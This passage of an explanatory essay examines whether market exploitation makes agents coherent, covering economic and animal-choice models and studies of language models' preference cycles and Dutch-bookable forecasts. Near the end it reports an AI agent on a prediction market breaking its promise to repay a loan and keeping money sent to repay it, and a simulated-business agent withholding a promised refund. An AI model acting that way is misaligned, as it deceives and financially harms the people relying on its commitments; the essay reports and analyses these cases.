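A trader with no rivals makes offers that are just good enough for the agent to accept, and she ends up with less food on all three days, losing about a third of a unit in total. Competing traders have to exchange food at fair rates, so she ends up with the food she started with. If she could predict how her preferences would change, even the trader with no rivals could take nothing from her.

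Competition then keeps the victim from losing money, so she is under no pressure to change her inconsistent preferences and can keep them indefinitely. A market like this would therefore be unlikely to make AI systems coherent.

The theorem covers only preferences that are separable over time, meaning, for example, that how much a consumer enjoys dinner on the third day doesn't depend on what she ate on the second. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* also offers an alternative to this condition. Yariv and Laibson (2004) considered transaction costs in an earlier version, *Safety in Markets*, and found that where trading is costly, a consumer can plausibly lose in this way, but only if she has wrong beliefs about her own future behaviour. Even if competition removes an exploiter's profit, costs such as a taxi's fuel remain.

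Trading in a market can leave someone worse off even without transaction costs. In another of Laibson's examples, a woman with the same daily preferences correctly foresees how they will change. She starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days, and trading at fair prices leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6 units, so nobody has taken any food from her. But by her preferences on the first day, the extra half unit doesn't make up for the worse third day. On the second and third days she is also worse off than if she had never traded.

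Competition doesn't guarantee that anyone will help naive customers learn, either. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half of the customers pay $60 in fees they didn't expect. Competition brings the opening price down to $70. A rival bank offers an honest account for $100 and warns everyone about the fees. But a customer who understands the warning can stay with the first bank and avoid the fees with $10 worth of effort, for a total of $80. The honest bank therefore gains none of the customers it educates, which Laibson calls the curse of education.

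### Which traders survive

Markets could also produce coherence by driving out incoherent traders, without changing any of them. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley study which traders keep or lose their wealth in markets. A simple case suggests that coherence may matter less than accuracy for a trader's survival.

Ann, Ben and Cara bet every day on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Each spends all their money on heads and tails tickets, dividing it in proportion to their degrees of belief. A winning ticket pays $1, and the prices adjust so that the payouts equal the money spent, which means the two prices always add up to $1.

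| Trader | Belief in heads | Belief in tails | Share of money spent on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Cara | 0.72 | 0.48 | 60% |

Heads multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Ben's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they start equal and 60 of the first 100 tosses land heads, Ann ends up with 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 times as much as Ben. Ben's beliefs are coherent but wrong, and over time his share of the wealth shrinks towards zero.

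Cara's degrees of belief add up to 1.2, so a bookie could make a Dutch book against her. Nobody can do so in this market, because a pair of tickets always costs $1. She places the same bets as Ann and does just as well. Selection acts on traders' bets, so an inconsistency can persist as long as the market's rules keep it from affecting those bets.

### Choosing in circles to stay alive

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that natural selection can produce intransitive choices, even though an animal that goes round in circles wastes energy. In their model, the options an animal doesn't choose still affect what it can expect in the future. For example, an available option can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

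An example shows how insurance can create a cycle. A bird needs 3 units of food over two days to survive. It has two of three kinds of food within reach, and both will still be there tomorrow. Food A always gives 1 unit, with a 20% chance of a second. Food B has a 40% chance of giving 3 units, and food C has an 80% chance of giving 2. Otherwise, B and C give nothing.

| Foods within reach | Chance of survival if the bird starts with each | Best start |
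|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 52%, B: 64% | B |
| B and C | B: 64%, C: 72% | C |
| C and A | C: 80%, A: 84% | A |

With B and C in reach, the bird should start with C. If C succeeds, another C will probably complete the meal, and if C fails, B can still supply all 3 units. The chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. With A and C in reach, a failure of C would be fatal, since neither food can supply 3 units in a day. The bird does better to start with A, which gives a survival chance of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84.

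The bird chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, yet each choice maximizes its chance of survival. It is an expected-utility maximizer whose choices look cyclic to anyone who ignores which options will be available tomorrow. With no other food available, A gives the bird a 36% chance of survival, while B and C each give it 64%. An exploiter who offered to swap one food supply for another under those conditions would find no cycle, because the bird would give up A for either of the others and never pay to get A back.

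In *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, McNamara, Trimmer and Houston found violations of transitivity in a different model. These arise because options take different amounts of time to use, according to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*. The university compares the animal to a property developer who renovates one house at a time. If house A would bring in $30,000 in three months and house B $50,000 in six, he might choose B. But if house C will come up for sale in three months and bring in $35,000 by month six, he should choose A now and C later.

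Some observed cycles are harder to explain in this way. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes worms that preferred a first odour to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The experimenters ruled out the boardroom explanation, that individual worms have consistent but different rankings. However, they had to search for the combination of doses that reliably produced the cycle. If worms seldom meet that combination in the soil, natural selection has had little chance to remove the cycle, which would fit Bales's weaker forecast.

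Choices may also become more consistent when more depends on them. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* found that monkeys chose more consistently when they were hungry. A full monkey loses little by taking the wrong piece of fruit. When one monkey, Ada, was full, several of her choices between pairs of foods formed cycles.

An animal can also lose by following a rule that suits the environment in which it evolved. Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may do equally well in the old environment but very differently in a new one, such as a laboratory. For example, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between options with different chances of food. After choosing some of the options, the birds learned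 early whether food was coming but could not use the information.

The starlings strongly preferred the option with the lower chance of food when they learned immediately whether food was coming, so they got less to eat. They lost this preference when they found out only just before the food was due. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculate that the same preference would maximize a bird's gains if the bird could act on the information, as a predator does when it abandons a hopeless chase. In the laboratory, the experimenters could keep the birds choosing the worse option just by controlling when they found out.

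## What tests of current AI systems show

A language model is a program trained on text to predict what comes next, and companies build chatbots and AI agents on top of these models. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions without letting it remember earlier ones, then compare its answers, which they cannot do with a starling. Most tests of a model's coherence involve no real payments, so they measure potential rather than actual losses.

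### Choosing among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from getting a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and then looked for utilities that would predict the answers.

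Fitted utilities matched the choices of larger models more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models' utilities for gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, were also closer to the average utility of the outcomes. On open-ended questions, such as which single painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

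Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four areas, including animals and public policy. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

These models could still be exploitable. There are about 20.7 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500, so if only 0.1% of them formed cycles, there would be more than 20,000 cycles, and an exploiter needs only one. Some of these cycles may be noise that would disappear if the exploiter repeated the questions, but he has time to look for a stable one.

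The method also averages away an inconsistency that an exploiter could use. If a model always picks whichever option comes first, it will pick each outcome half the time across both orders, and the method will record this as indifference. But an exploiter could get the model to pick either option by listing it first.

A forced choice also can't reveal a preferential gap, because a model with one still has to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but Thornley's test, which adds a dollar to one option, would provide better evidence.

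Models are less consistent when they have to give numbers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements of a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for an item. In examples involving flights, apartments and hotels, they found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so the results don't contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But a shopping agent that relied on such judgements would be spending its user's money on an inconsistent basis.

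### Forecasts that a bookie could bet against

Probabilities are easier to test because the axioms define exactly how they should relate to each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, sets of related questions. They used ten checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1, and scored each failure by the profit a trader could guarantee from it.

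Their imaginary trader deals with an automated market maker that rewards him for moving a price closer to the truth, according to the logarithm of the change. For an event with probability *p* and a negation with probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is

$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right)$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, give a profit of about 0.01. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is also 0.1 away from 1, but they give a profit of nearly 0.06, because an error of a few percentage points matters more when the probability should be close to zero.

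More consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and on some checks the correlation exceeded 0.9. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried to improve a forecaster with a program that generated related questions, worked out how a trader could profit from the answers, and adjusted the forecasts to remove the profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program used but not on others, and it didn't make them more accurate.

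Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, looked for the best Dutch book against a whole set of forecasts. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events, such as a small rise the next day. They asked each question in a fresh session. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4, a small rise 0.3833, and one or the other 0.8167. Using tickets that pay $1 if the event happens, a bookie could buy the first two from the model, sell it the third, and make 3.3 cents.

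All 15 models were incoherent on average. The guaranteed profit per dollar of ticket face value ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. By the same measure, the agent that believed in heads to degree 0.6 and in tails to degree 0.7 loses 15 cents. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, was more coherent on this test than newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

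GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, which would let an exploiter plan his bets. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less coherent. The remarks with the largest effect raised the exploiter's guaranteed profit about tenfold. An exploiter who could write the questions as well as place the bets could therefore create some of the incoherence himself. But nobody could bet against these forecasts, and Andrews and Sarkar tested the remarks on only one model and one kind of question.

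### One conversation or many

Much of this incoherence disappears when the model can see its other answers. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit fell to roughly what rounding alone would produce.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern with 30 sets of questions about future events. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the sets were open to a Dutch book in almost every combination of model and rule tested. When they asked the questions in a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4. The test covered only three simple rules, so it doesn't show that a long conversation stays coherent.

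Filbry and colleagues also tested how models update their beliefs. They invented classes of protein, told each model how likely every experimental result was for each class, and let it choose experiments to identify an unknown protein. Models that had to answer immediately ended up giving the right class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a program that used conditionalization. When Gemma 4 could write out its reasoning first, it matched the program. Even without a bookie, bad updating led the models to choose worse experiments and draw worse conclusions from the results.

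A bookie could also profit from bad updating, and Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculated how much. Let *D* be the distance between an agent's current forecast and the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next piece of evidence. If the agent can't lose more than it has, the largest share of its wealth that a bookie can be certain of taking is

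$$\frac{D}{1+D}$$

The agent in the football example gives its team a 0.3 probability of winning the cup. It expects to raise this to 0.5 if the team wins the semi-final and lower it to 0 if the team loses, which averages 0.25. So *D* is 0.05, and a bookie could take up to about 4.8% of the agent's money.

In experiments mostly on statistical models rather than chatbots, incoherence changed which data a model chose to collect next. The harm from a changed choice depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were, so correcting an inconsistency doesn't help much if the corrected forecast is just as wrong.

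### Why Goldstein expects the incoherence to last

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that larger models won't solve the problem, because it comes from how language models produce answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, then outputs the most probable word or picks one at random according to the probabilities.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
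|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When the model is asked to choose between A and B, it gives A a probability of 0.6, because two rankings with a total probability of 0.6 put A above B. It likewise gives B a probability of 0.6 against C, and C a probability of 0.6 against A. If it always outputs the more probable answer, its choices form a cycle. The company board that voted by majority had the same problem, with directors in place of rankings. A model that picks at random can contradict itself with only two rankings.

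Goldstein builds a Dutch book in a similar way. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the model has three hypotheses about their probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most probable answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". If each ticket pays $100, the model will buy tickets on A and B for $70 in total and sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty could average the hypotheses and give the coherent answers 21%, 25% and 46%. The model's answers are incoherent because it outputs the most probable answer instead of the average.

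One of three replies Goldstein considers is that a model may keep its answers consistent within a conversation. He accepts this, and suggests that the coherent agent may then be the conversation rather than the model. Filbry and colleagues' results support both points, since the same models were mostly coherent within one conversation and incoherent across several.

Another reply is that the model may have coherent beliefs hidden inside it. Goldstein answers that these wouldn't work as beliefs unless they combined with desires to produce coherent actions. He may be right about what beliefs are, but whether someone can exploit the model depends only on its outputs.

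The last reply is that the model could become certain about preferences and probabilities, or deliberately give related questions probabilities that don't match. Goldstein thinks either would make it worse at predicting text, which is varied and full of disagreement. This is the weakest part of his argument, because developers train models to give good answers, not only to predict text. GPT-OSS-120B's repeated answers show that a model can be nearly certain what number to report. The low rate of cycles in the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested also suggests that the rankings behind those models' answers mostly agree. Goldstein leaves open how common the failures are.

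He sees a possible benefit for safety, since people might be able to take resources from a rogue AI by money-pumping it, even if it knew about the weakness. But this would work only in separate conversations with no shared record of the AI's trades.

### Another meaning of incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also report incoherence in language models, but they use a different definition, based on whether a model makes the same mistake every time or a different one each time. They split a model's error into bias, its consistent tendency toward a wrong answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers across attempts.

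$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts each. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, this share fell with model size on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. The researchers infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

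An agent can violate the axioms without any variance, as the professor's cyclic but perfectly predictable choices show. It can also vary while satisfying every axiom, for example by tossing a coin whenever it is indifferent. So this paper doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*, even though this paper finds more incoherence in some larger models and *Utility Engineering* finds less.

The ratio can also mislead, because it rises when bias falls even if variance stays the same. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has 2 for both. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the larger model's answers are no more scattered and its total error is less than half as large. Bias is also measured against the answer the test counts as correct, so it may not reflect a goal of the model's own.

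Variance in an agent's choices can still help an exploiter who can keep starting new conversations. Suppose the agent has a 1-in-30 chance of accepting a bad trade in each conversation, independent of the others. If the exploiter offers the trade in 100 conversations, the chance that the agent accepts at least once is about 97%.

### A loan on a prediction market

In AI Village, a virtual community of AI agents, each agent has its own computer and memory file and pursues an assigned goal for a week or more. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was assigned to earn as much as possible on Manifold, a prediction market that uses a play currency called mana. A user lent it 5,000 mana at 3% monthly interest, and it promised to repay the loan. Torn and Chan used the logs to reconstruct what happened next in *Exploring the Mechanisms Behind Opus 4.6's Refusal to Pay Back Its Loan* (2026).

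When the loan was nearly due, Manifold had a market on whether the agent would repay it. People who had bet on the outcome began sending the agent offers of help and advice.

| Event | Effect on the agent's mana | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bets with the loan | lost most of it, by the model's own later account | risky bets |
| A user broke into its account | lost 1,765, returned 11 minutes later | poor security |
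| Partial repayment | paid 100 | a promise it later broke |
| A user sent money to repay the loan | kept 5,010 | the sender's trust |
| An offer of 10,000 if it didn't repay | nothing, since it dismissed the offer as fake | suspicion |

None of these losses came from a cycle in the agent's preferences. The partial repayment comes closest, since an agent that was going to default would have done better to pay nothing. But the agent seems to have changed its plan between the payment and the default, so its preferences may not have conflicted at any one time.

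The lender trusted a borrower that would not repay, a mistake the driver in Parfit's desert avoided. Before the break-in, the borrower had noted that nobody could force it to repay, though it still intended to. Torn and Chan doubt that it defaulted simply to maximize its mana, because it could then have replied to the offer of 10,000 at no cost. They think the break-in and warnings from other agents made it distrust everyone who mentioned the loan. They studied a single case in which all these things happened close together, so they can't separate the causes.

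Torn and Chan also mention a case from Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by Andon Labs. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund, then reasoned that it would be better not to give one. There too, the other party lost money.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a 2025 study of simulated markets in which language models traded only with each other. They priced assets close to their real value, with smaller bubbles than in experiments with people. But accurate pricing is mainly evidence of good forecasting, and it doesn't show how the same models would respond to someone looking for a cycle in their preferences.

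### Whether exploiters made the models coherent

Coherence rose in both sets of tests without needing an exploiter. In the preference tests, which themselves involved no trades, it rose with model size. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, it rose when the model could reason first or see its other answers.

Training on text can even work against coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers two writers who disagree about a claim and have different styles. A model that predicts text perfectly will be more confident of the claim when a question resembles the first writer's work than when it resembles the second's. If the model gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in one style and 0.4 in the other, a bookie can buy a ticket from it for 40 cents that pays $1 if the claim is true, then sell the ticket back for 60 cents. Training on more text from the same writers wouldn't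 remove the difference.

Dragonevskiy then added an exploiter to the training, a program that calculated the most profitable bets against a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training penalized the model for the program's profit. In half of the first runs, the model became coherent in a useless way, for instance by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Dragonevskiy therefore added an accuracy term, which scored the model's probabilities against known facts. The table gives the bookie's guaranteed profit in cents per dollar of tickets.

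| Training | Claim and its negation (median) | Same claim in two question formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 23.7 | 9.7 |
| Factual questions | 28.2 | 11.6 |
| Factual questions and accuracy term | 11.8 | 13.7 |
| Factual questions, accuracy term and exploiter | 0.15 | 4.1 |

Training on factual questions alone made the model more accurate but slightly easier to exploit. Training with the exploiter made it much more coherent without making it less accurate, and the improvement carried over to new claims and to one logical pattern that the training hadn't included. The method was less reliable at 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs lost much of its accuracy on facts. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the training dealt only with beliefs, so the results don't show that an exploiter would remove cyclic preferences.

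This is the clearest evidence that exploitation can produce coherence, but the exploiter was a few lines of the training program and, like the traders inside a logical inductor, never had to exist outside the system. The agent on Manifold, by contrast, faced real people who were trying to profit from its decisions. It wrote "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE" in its memory file, which protected it from some of them but did not settle how much a promise should count against its goal of earning mana.
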